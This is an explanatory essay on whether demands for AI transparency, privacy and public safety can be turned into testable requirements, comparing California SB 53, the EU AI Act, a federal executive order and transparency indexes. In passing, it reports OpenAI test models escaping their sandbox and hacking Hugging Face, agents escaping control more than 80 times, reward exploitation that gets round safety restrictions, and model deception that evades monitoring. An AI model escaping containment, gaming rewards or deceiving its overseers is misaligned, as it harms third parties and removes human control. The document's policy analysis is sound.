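# Whether demands for AI transparency, privacy and public safety can be tested on frontier models

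## What critics ask for, and what makes a demand testable

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In a June 2026 Pew Research survey, 51% of American adults said they use AI chatbots, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New York State warns against sharing personal information with AI chatbots* (2026). Campaign groups, researchers and public officials demand that frontier models be transparent, protect privacy and be safe for the public. A requirement is a demand worded so that an outsider can say whether a named party has met it. Whether a demand can become a requirement depends partly on its wording and partly on whether anyone has a test that could show whether it has been met.

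In April 2025 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American campaign group, told a California working group that transparency is "a cornerstone of effective AI governance". CDT (2025) said that researchers need information to study AI's risks and benefits, and that the public needs it to understand systems that affect their lives. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the academics who score AI companies on disclosure each year called sharing what companies keep to themselves "an essential public good".

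The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says "Companies shouldn't violate user privacy to develop AI." It wants laws that reduce the personal data, including training data, that companies collect, use, keep and disclose. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, from May 2026, combines privacy and transparency in one demand: "we need to know how the AI systems work and how they treat us".

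On public safety, Hatheway (2026) asked for "independent testing that doesn't rely on company assurances alone" in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Officials have used broader language. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release on the state's suit against OpenAI, alleges that the company developed models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public".

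Some of these demands are much easier to test than others. EFF also wants AI companies to insist on a warrant before they give chat logs to the police, and an auditor with access to the records could check whether they did so for each request. Nobody can check whether a company protects something "adequately" until somebody says how much protection is adequate.

### The case against fixed standards

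In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025), Anthropic argued that the law should make the largest developers publish their safety practices but leave the choice of tests open. It said rigid government standards would be counterproductive because "evaluation methods become outdated within months". An evaluation here means a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or reveals.

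Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers, notes that most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination. A law that required a fixed score on one named test could therefore become easier to satisfy every year without any model becoming safer.

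Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had nearly the opposite complaint in June 2026. The US government had begun to influence which frontier models could go on general release, using unpublished criteria, and Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He argued that officials with no standard to apply will keep refusing approval, and that each week of refusal is expensive because a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. He accepted that the security concerns were serious but doubted that a hasty standard would help. One written the next day "may well become irrelevant by September", and he thought developers learn what good safeguards look like only through widespread use.

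OpenAI's leaders have made a related case for broad release. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes them comparing AI with cars, which society made safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. The comparison still leaves room for fixed standards, because a seat-belt law is a fixed requirement that is easy to check.

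The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, liked the flexibility of the voluntary commitments that leading developers made with the White House in autumn 2026, but wanted to know which agency or document would determine whether a company's internal controls are "robust", and whether a favourable audit would protect the company from legal action. It also worried that large firms were shaping the rules without smaller ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe raises a similar suspicion in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many in the industry sincerely hold their safety views, but that large US developers also have commercial reasons to care about the rules as cheaper rivals catch up.

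Anthropic objects to a law that freezes a test, while Ball and Cato object to a government that can punish or refuse without saying what it wants. A rule-maker can partly meet both objections by fixing the duty in law and letting an agency revise the test and the score. Anthropic moved in this direction in its 2026 framework, under which an agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover, and could update the guidance on implementation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the framework as ranging from transparency to government authority to block dangerous deployments, which goes well beyond the company's 2025 position. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in July 2026 and asked for testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

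It is unclear who would revise the tests. Ball doubted that the administration had the technical staff to do it, and Hatheway distrusts any body that the companies under review help to design. A pass mark that changes every few months is also hard to plan for, which was half of Ball's original complaint. The risk that tests will become obsolete is a good reason to keep named tests out of statutes, but it does little to justify leaving out the duty itself.

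### How developers train, test and release a model

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well across a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from rewards for completing tasks. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports a concern that a model can learn to exploit the reward system, even by getting round safety restrictions.

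Most developers of leading systems do not disclose where their training data came from, according to the survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025). Those that do tend to describe it in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces one such description, covering two Claude models of 2025: public internet material up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. A reader can learn the kinds of source from this list, but not whether any particular person's records were included.

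During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Testers may receive a checkpoint from before the end of training, so their results may apply to a version the public never uses. The public uses a product that combines the model with standing instructions, filters that block some requests and answers, and often tools such as web search.

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model, what it found and which safeguards it added. A developer framework is a published plan for the company's models in general, which says which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each level of capability triggers. Companies began to publish these plans voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later.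 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve that have done so.

### What the three words can mean

The Stanford group calls a company transparent if it publicly discloses significant information about its practices. The group distinguishes this from openness, which means that anyone can download a model's weights. DeepSeek and Meta have released weights but still score badly on disclosure. Other people who ask for transparency want AI-made text, images or video to be marked so that viewers know where they came from. Still others want to see how a model reached an answer. The closest thing available is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they reply, but developers cannot assume that it is a true account. A company could meet one of these demands without meeting the others, for example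 by marking every image its model makes but telling the public nothing about its training data.

Privacy covers even more ground. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, distinguish five kinds of incident:

- A model repeats personal data from its training set.
- Users' conversations leak, or users consent to uses of them that they did not understand.
- An assistant acting on someone's behalf passes on what it has read in their messages or files.
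- A model infers something private, such as a location, from material that looked harmless.
- A model with search tools gathers scattered public facts about one person.

Their example of the last kind is a ChatGPT research query that returned the name of someone's cat from a comment in a web page's code. Pet names are common answers to password-recovery questions.

Research covers these meanings of privacy unevenly. Mireshghallah and Li examined 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection of conversations. Less than 8% dealt with inference, aggregation or leaks through assistants. Anyone writing a privacy requirement today will therefore find far more tests for some meanings of the word than for others, and the meanings with the most tests are not necessarily the ones that worry the public.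 Buffalo Toronto Public Media reported guidance from New York State's consumer-protection officials, who told residents to assume that a company will collect whatever they type into a chatbot and use it for training, and that a human reviewer may read it.

Some critics concerned with safety ask what a model can do, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Others ask whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to get around them. A model can have dangerous abilities behind strong safeguards, or weak safeguards but few dangerous abilities, so testing its abilities reveals little about its safeguards, and vice versa. Public safety can also mean the developer's own conduct. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI was testing these models internally, so even a perfect score for the public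 version of ChatGPT would have had no bearing on them.

### The five parts of a testable requirement

A testable requirement has to state the object tested, the property, the measure, the pass mark, and who tests with what evidence.

The object of a demand may be a model, a product or a company. The property is what is demanded of that object, and test-builders often leave it unspecified. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the security and safety of AI agents and found that most lack a stated requirement. Developers still tune their systems to such benchmarks, so the scoring rule becomes the working definition of "safe" even though no one has argued for it.

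The measure is the quantity or observation that stands for the property, and the pass mark is the value at which the requirement counts as met. Neither has to be a number. For example, "The developer publishes a system card on the day of release" can be tested with a yes-or-no measure. When the property comes in degrees and there is no pass mark, the developer decides afterwards whether a result was good enough. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies, found that developer frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

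*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording who ran the evaluation, what access they had, whether anyone managed their conflicts of interest, and which materials others can inspect. Many requirements fail because verifiers lack the access they need. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) compares the level of access needed for the evidence a rule accepts (*A*) with the level an independent verifier can obtain (*V*). The verifier can check compliance if *V* is at least as high as *A*. Otherwise there is an audit gap, which the developer may be able to close by granting controlled access, or which may need tools that nobody yet uses at scale. Even a rule that is clear in law can have this gap. Hatheway's comparison with medicines is useful but proves less than she wants, because drug companies conduct their own clinical trials under a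 framework that the regulator sets. Independence can mean an outside tester or outside control over how the company tests, and a requirement should specify which.

Take a demand that sounds clear enough: "the model must not reveal personal data".

| Part | What the sentence supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "the model" | Which version, and whether with search, memory and filters |
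| Property | "reveal personal data" | Whose data, to whom, and whether public facts or correct guesses count |
| Measure | Nothing | What to count, and over which prompts |
| Pass mark | "must not", so presumably zero | A level that a test of finite length can confirm |
| Tester and evidence | Nothing | Who writes the prompts, who checks the answers, who sees the records |

A filled-in version might read: "An outside assessor with the full transcripts finds that the consumer product, with web search off, gives a private person's true home address in fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts drawn at random from an agreed pool." The figure is only an illustration, but it cannot be zero, because no number of prompts without a leak can show that leaks never happen. If the true rate of leaks is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/10,000, that chance falls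 to 5% at about 30,000 prompts, so a test of that length with no leaks supports the claim "fewer than 1 in 10,000" with 95% confidence. If there is one leak, the same claim requires about 47,000 prompts.

The rewritten rule has its own drawbacks. A product that refused every question about a person would pass, so the rule probably needs a second measure of how often the product answers harmless questions. The assessor needs a list of true addresses to check against, and that list is personal data. Testing with random prompts reveals little about what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. With web search off, the rule does not cover the cat's name.

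### Sound demands without a test

A demand can be sound even if no test for it exists. The case for insisting that a model be unable to help a stranger make a biological weapon rests on the size of the harm, whether or not anyone can measure the model's ability to help. An evaluation can show that a model does help, but it is much harder to show that it cannot, because performance depends heavily on the examples and prompts testers use, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains.

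*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, makes a general point: "What can be measured, in other words, does not vouch for what cannot." It argues that the range of possible harms from a general-purpose model is open-ended, so no overall test is sure to reveal them all. It cites the British government's AI testing institute, which said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet show with confidence that a system is safe.

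A rule-maker in this position can require the closest thing that can be tested and say openly that it is a stand-in. They can also restrict release until better evidence exists, though this has the drawbacks Ball describes. They should not let the stand-in replace the demand. A company could follow the rule about addresses and still keep its users' conversations for years, and a regulator who had required nothing more would have no grounds to object.

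## Turning a demand into a requirement that a developer can fail

Lawmakers who turn a demand into a legal requirement must decide who sets the pass mark and when the developer learns it. American and European rules for frontier models differ widely on both.

| Legal instrument | Who decides what counts as failure | When the developer learns the standard | What failure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
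| California's SB 53 | The developer, in a plan it writes and publishes | Before release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | The developer proposes, and the European Commission can disagree | Partly before release, partly when the Commission reviews the work | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's nuisance and unfair-competition law | A court | After the event | $2,500 per violation, court orders and surrender of profits |
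| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who decides only whether a model is covered | When the government tells it | No legal penalty |

### A plan the company writes for itself

Since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company can break the law by ignoring its developer framework, which was previously a voluntary publication. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model that uses a trillion weights for every token would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose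 corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These numbers determine who is covered, but they do not measure danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls computing power a screen rather than a definition of risk. Developers can arrange a project to stay under a limit, better algorithms can achieve the same ability with less computing, and a little extra training can change what a model does. SB 53 counts the extra training, but this helps only if it pushes the total over the limit. Outsiders also have trouble checking the total because the developer holds the records. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and aim for ones that outsiders can verify.

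The law covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. This definition excludes a chatbot that harms a thousand people in separate incidents, as well as almost everything privacy campaigners complain about.

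Some of the duties are easy to check. Anyone can look online to see whether a large developer has published a framework, whether it addresses the ten topics on the statutory list, and whether a transparency report came out by the day of release. The topics include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its own models. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no standard for how good that approach has to be.

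That gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vague language. A company could meet the duty to publish by promising to "apply expert judgement to severe risks", and nobody could easily show that it had broken that promise. A company that commits to exact thresholds gives the Attorney General something to enforce, though it can lower those thresholds later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. This freedom to revise answers Anthropic's worry about tests that go out of date, but it also lets the company that takes the test rewrite it.

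Checking whether a company has followed its framework requires internal records, and the public sees few of them. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They send summaries of risks from internal use of their models to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This is broadly right, although SB 53 makes whistleblowing easier by protecting employees who work on these risks and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. The Attorney General also planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To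 Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, and the penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignores its reporting duties faces no fine under that clause.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

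After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. A lawyer could argue that the incident was reportable, but would have to show both deception and increased catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and has since asked California for a tougher law.

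### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public argument over whether a company had broken its own framework under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. High means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets.

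OpenAI gave the model a High cyber rating as a precaution, saying it "cannot rule out" that the model was capable enough. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber evaluations, but OpenAI regarded passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, lists the safeguards that a High rating triggers: tighter security, protection against misuse by the public, help for cyber defenders, and protection against the model acting deceptively when the company uses it heavily for internal work. The dispute was over the last of these, which OpenAI calls safeguards against misalignment.

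The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own framework. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only where high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

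Even if everyone had accepted OpenAI's reading, someone would still have had to show whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate" it on proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed this, but also that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that the company could not prove the new one lacked this ability.

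OpenAI treated uncertainty about cyber ability as a reason to apply safeguards, and uncertainty about autonomy as a reason not to. It may have had good reason, for example if its proxy tests for autonomy gave clearer results than its cyber tests. But the choice of how to treat uncertainty matters as much as the phrase "in conjunction with". For a model already rated High in cybersecurity, the possible rules give the following results.

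| Rule for requiring misalignment safeguards | Autonomy demonstrated | Autonomy neither demonstrated nor ruled out | Autonomy ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cyber rating is enough | Required | Required | Required |
| High cyber rating plus demonstrated autonomy | Required | Not required | Not required |
| High cyber rating plus autonomy that cannot be ruled out | Required | Required | Not required |

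With no definitive test available, GPT-5.3-Codex seems to belong in the middle column, where the rules give different results. One extra clause could have settled the case. If OpenAI had wanted the strict rule, it could have promised the safeguards "for every model treated as High in cybersecurity, whatever its autonomy". To support its own reading, it could have written something like "the safeguards are required unless the model completes fewer than half of the tasks in a named set that take a skilled person eight hours." These figures are invented and open to reasonable dispute, but an outsider with the test results could tell whether the company had complied. The clause should also specify whether it applies before public release, before heavy internal use, or both, since Nolan's two accounts of the safeguards differ on this.

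Under SB 53, a false statement about following a framework is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable. The penalty clause lists failing to follow a framework separately, with no such exception, so a court could in principle accept that OpenAI honestly believed its reading and still find that it had not followed its own. SB 53 also required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days if the system card materially changed the existing rule, but nothing more if the card only explained it. In contract cases, courts often settle this sort of question by reading ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, and a legislature could adopt the same rule for frameworks.

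Nobody appears to have settled the dispute in public. In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In July Fortune reported the same disagreement but no ruling. By then Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, had begun to argue that OpenAI could no longer claim that its models lacked autonomy, because the models that hacked Hugging Face had operated independently for days. His argument is strong for those models, but they were later and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it proves little about GPT-5.3-Codex itself.

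The July hack also exposed loose wording one level higher, at "Critical", where OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought the hack met a plain reading of the threshold, but conceded that the phrase might refer only to models that can exploit more serious flaws than the ones used in the hack. A model also reaches "Critical" if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. This second test doesn't depend on the severity of the flaws, but a tester would still have to decide whether Hugging Face was well defended. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to comply with the framework it publishes, although the Preparedness Framework was voluntary when OpenAI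 wrote it and Fortune's July article still describes it that way.

### A duty to keep up with the state of the art

The EU AI Act also leaves much of the detail to developers, but gives a regulator more say over whether their choices are good enough. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The provider must evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

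The standard set by "state of the art" changes as evaluation methods improve. To check whether a developer has met it, a tester would collect the developer's evaluation reports and compare its methods with the best ones available when it ran the evaluations. The tester would check, for example, whether the model was given the tools a real attacker would have, and whether other evaluators had already shown that one of the tests was unreliable. Specialists can answer such questions, though they will sometimes disagree. A changing standard avoids the problem of obsolete tests, but it makes it harder for a developer to know in advance that it has done enough.

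The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail of Article 55. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs can rely on the Code to show that it meets the article until a harmonised European standard is available. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Departing from the Code is therefore not in itself an offence.

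The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework, as SB 53 does, but is stricter about what the framework must contain. Signatories must define risk tiers in measurable terms and say in advance what would make a risk acceptable, though they still choose the tiers themselves. The Code's incident rules are also broader than California's. They cover serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, and give the company five days to make its first report, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

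Under SB 53 a weak threshold is lawful if the company publishes it and keeps to it, but under Article 55 the Commission can find that the threshold itself fails to address systemic risk. That power is an advantage if the Commission has the staff and access to make such judgements. If it does not, outsiders will see little difference between the two systems.

### Leaving the judgement to a court

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI under older law on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that his suit is the first by a state over the cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed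 its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second alleges a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

News accounts of the suit do not mention SB 53. The statute could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and lawyers often use that word to base claims on violations of other statutes. It is unconfirmed whether Bonta's complaint does this.

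The claim about misleading statements is the easier one to test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it tested under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. A court can compare those assurances with the company's logs and internal messages from the same weeks.

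The nuisance claim has no comparable standard. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as the L.A. Times reported, and that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. The court will probably need experts to explain what a careful laboratory would have done in 2026, and they will probably disagree. Other developers will learn the standard from the judgment, at least for facts like these.

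OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. If all the leading laboratories had the same problem, that is some evidence that OpenAI was not unusually careless, but weaker evidence that it was careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios even though most of the industry did without them. Although it was not a nuisance case, it shows that common practice need not be the legal standard.

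The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control during tests. IBTimes UK notes that the figure comes from the company's own reports and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations quite differently, but the orders Bonta wants, which would require OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits, probably matter more.

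An open-ended legal standard can cover conduct that no legislator thought to define, and a court can force a company to produce records that an outside researcher would never see. Both are large advantages when an incident falls outside the definitions in SB 53. But a court applies the standard after the damage is done. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### A threshold the public cannot see

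The federal government keeps its threshold for frontier models secret. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

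The published order sets no standard that a covered model must meet before release, so it contains no requirement that a developer could fail. It provides only for a threshold at which a model is covered, and it rules out reading this part as authority for mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

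Officials met their 1 August deadline for the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition from the left and the right wanted it published, that the companies that had read it were big, and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

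There is a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) acknowledges that if the government published its tests, adversaries could work out which attacks it can and cannot detect. Developers could also train models to do well or badly on the tests. But Hickok objects that smaller companies, researchers and journalists cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Outside testers therefore cannot check any of this, and even a developer that wants to cooperate may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

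De Mooy proposes borrowing from export controls. For decades the American government has published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the limit and know whether it needed permission. For AI, she wants officials to publish the capabilities that trigger a review, or a computing threshold that they update, and to keep the detailed tests secret. A developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether its model will face review.

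The comparison with encryption key length works better for computing power than for capabilities. Engineers who count the bits in a key will all get the same answer. They have no equivalent way to decide whether a model "can automate a cyberattack" unless the government also publishes a test, which is the part it has the most reason to keep secret. A developer could still use a published description of the capability to run its own evaluations and make an informed guess. Computing power is the trigger most like key length, but De Mooy herself considers it a poor guide to risk, so she treats it only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

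Her other proposals are easier to adopt because they don't reveal any tests. She wants a maximum review period, after which release is the default, and a fixed list of possible decisions, each with written reasons. She also wants a right of appeal and yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. These rules would let outsiders check whether the government followed its own procedure, even if they could not check its verdict on a model.

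### Filling in the numbers

Researchers have tried to supply the measures that legislators left out. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov, Staab and colleagues (2024) turned the EU AI Act's broad principles into eighteen technical requirements for language models. They tied twelve of these, including robustness, resistance to cyberattack, privacy, fairness and the avoidance of harmful content, to benchmarks. There was no suitable benchmark for the other six, which include explainability (whether people can understand why a model gave an answer) and corrigibility (whether people can correct or stop it).

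COMPL-AI gives a regulator scores, but the regulator still has to decide what to do with them. If a model gets 0.8 out of 1 for fairness, the regulator can't tell from the Act whether that is enough. *Governance-as-Code* goes further, with 43 criteria that a computer program can check, each with a threshold that the authors chose themselves.

If a requirement sets a threshold, two people who run the same check on the same data should reach the same verdict. That alone would have shortened the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. The verdict could still be wrong, because the threshold may be too high or too low, or the check may measure the wrong thing.

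OpenAI's system card has examples of both problems. To judge whether models could troubleshoot laboratory work in biology, the company tested 12 experts with PhDs and took the 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. In a group of 12, that figure depends mostly on the best three or so, and another dozen experts might have produced a noticeably different one. For a second biology test, OpenAI reported a median expert score of 42% and a "consensus" expert score of 54%. A model that scored 48% would beat the median but not the consensus. The choice between these thresholds depends on how much risk is acceptable as well as on the data.

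Chance can also decide a close result. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, and its predecessor scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, for 102 attempts, so the gap is about three attempts. If the true success rate were 90%, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 102), or about three percentage points. This calculation treats repeated attempts at one challenge as independent, which probably understates the error. If a legal pass mark were 88%, a rerun could easily put either model on the other side of it. A rule with a pass mark needs to specify how many attempts the tester makes and how to handle results that are too close to call.

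A test can give a precise score and still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI warns that CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and that its own simulated networks lack the defenders and monitoring of a well-protected target. A law that set 90% on CVE-Bench as the limit for dangerous cyber ability would be easy to apply, but it would miss a model that was mediocre at attacking websites and excellent at attacking operating systems.

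These are stronger reasons to publish a number with its grounds and a review date than to have no number. Critics can show that a 36.4% threshold rests on 12 people and ask for a larger sample. They have much less to challenge when a developer promises in its framework that safeguards will be "sufficient".

In Europe, official numbers or test methods would normally come from harmonised standards, technical documents that a company can follow to be presumed compliant with the law. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write AI standards by April 2025. The work ran late, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The request covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the general-purpose models in Article 55. The Code of Practice was written to fill that gap for frontier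 developers, but it lets the companies set most of the numbers they have to meet.

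## Checking what a developer has disclosed

After a developer publishes a document, someone still has to judge whether it discloses enough. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have done this since 2023 for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model that others can build products on, so the index includes some companies well behind the frontier. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each.

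### How a company earns a point

Each indicator has a name, a short question, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of an adequate answer. The question for "Data acquisition methods" is "What methods does the developer use to acquire data used to build the model?" According to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google's answer began "We acquire data using most of these industry methods" and then listed kinds of material, such as web documents, code, images and video.

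The scorers gave Google zero. Elsewhere the index distinguishes between public datasets, web crawling, data from the company's own users, licensed data, new work by people and text generated by other models. "Most of these" doesn't tell a reader which ones Google used, or whether it trained on its users' activity.

The 2025 edition is stricter than earlier ones about vague answers. A company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after pre-training. To earn a point for an evaluation that outsiders can repeat, it must release the code and the prompts. Other rules are more lenient, and a developer can earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. For example, a developer that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by saying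 it lacks the figure and naming the company that has it.

Two members of the team scored every answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Some of that agreement is luck, because most answers initially earned nothing. Two people awarding points at random at the average initial rate of about 31% would agree 57% of the time. After correcting for this, agreement was about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is good for judgements about prose.

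Each company then received its scores and had a week to make a first response. Companies clarified or corrected their answers on an average of about 19 indicators. This raised the average score by nearly 10 points, about a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. This stage benefited the public because the answers went into published reports, but it also favoured companies with staff to spare for the correspondence.

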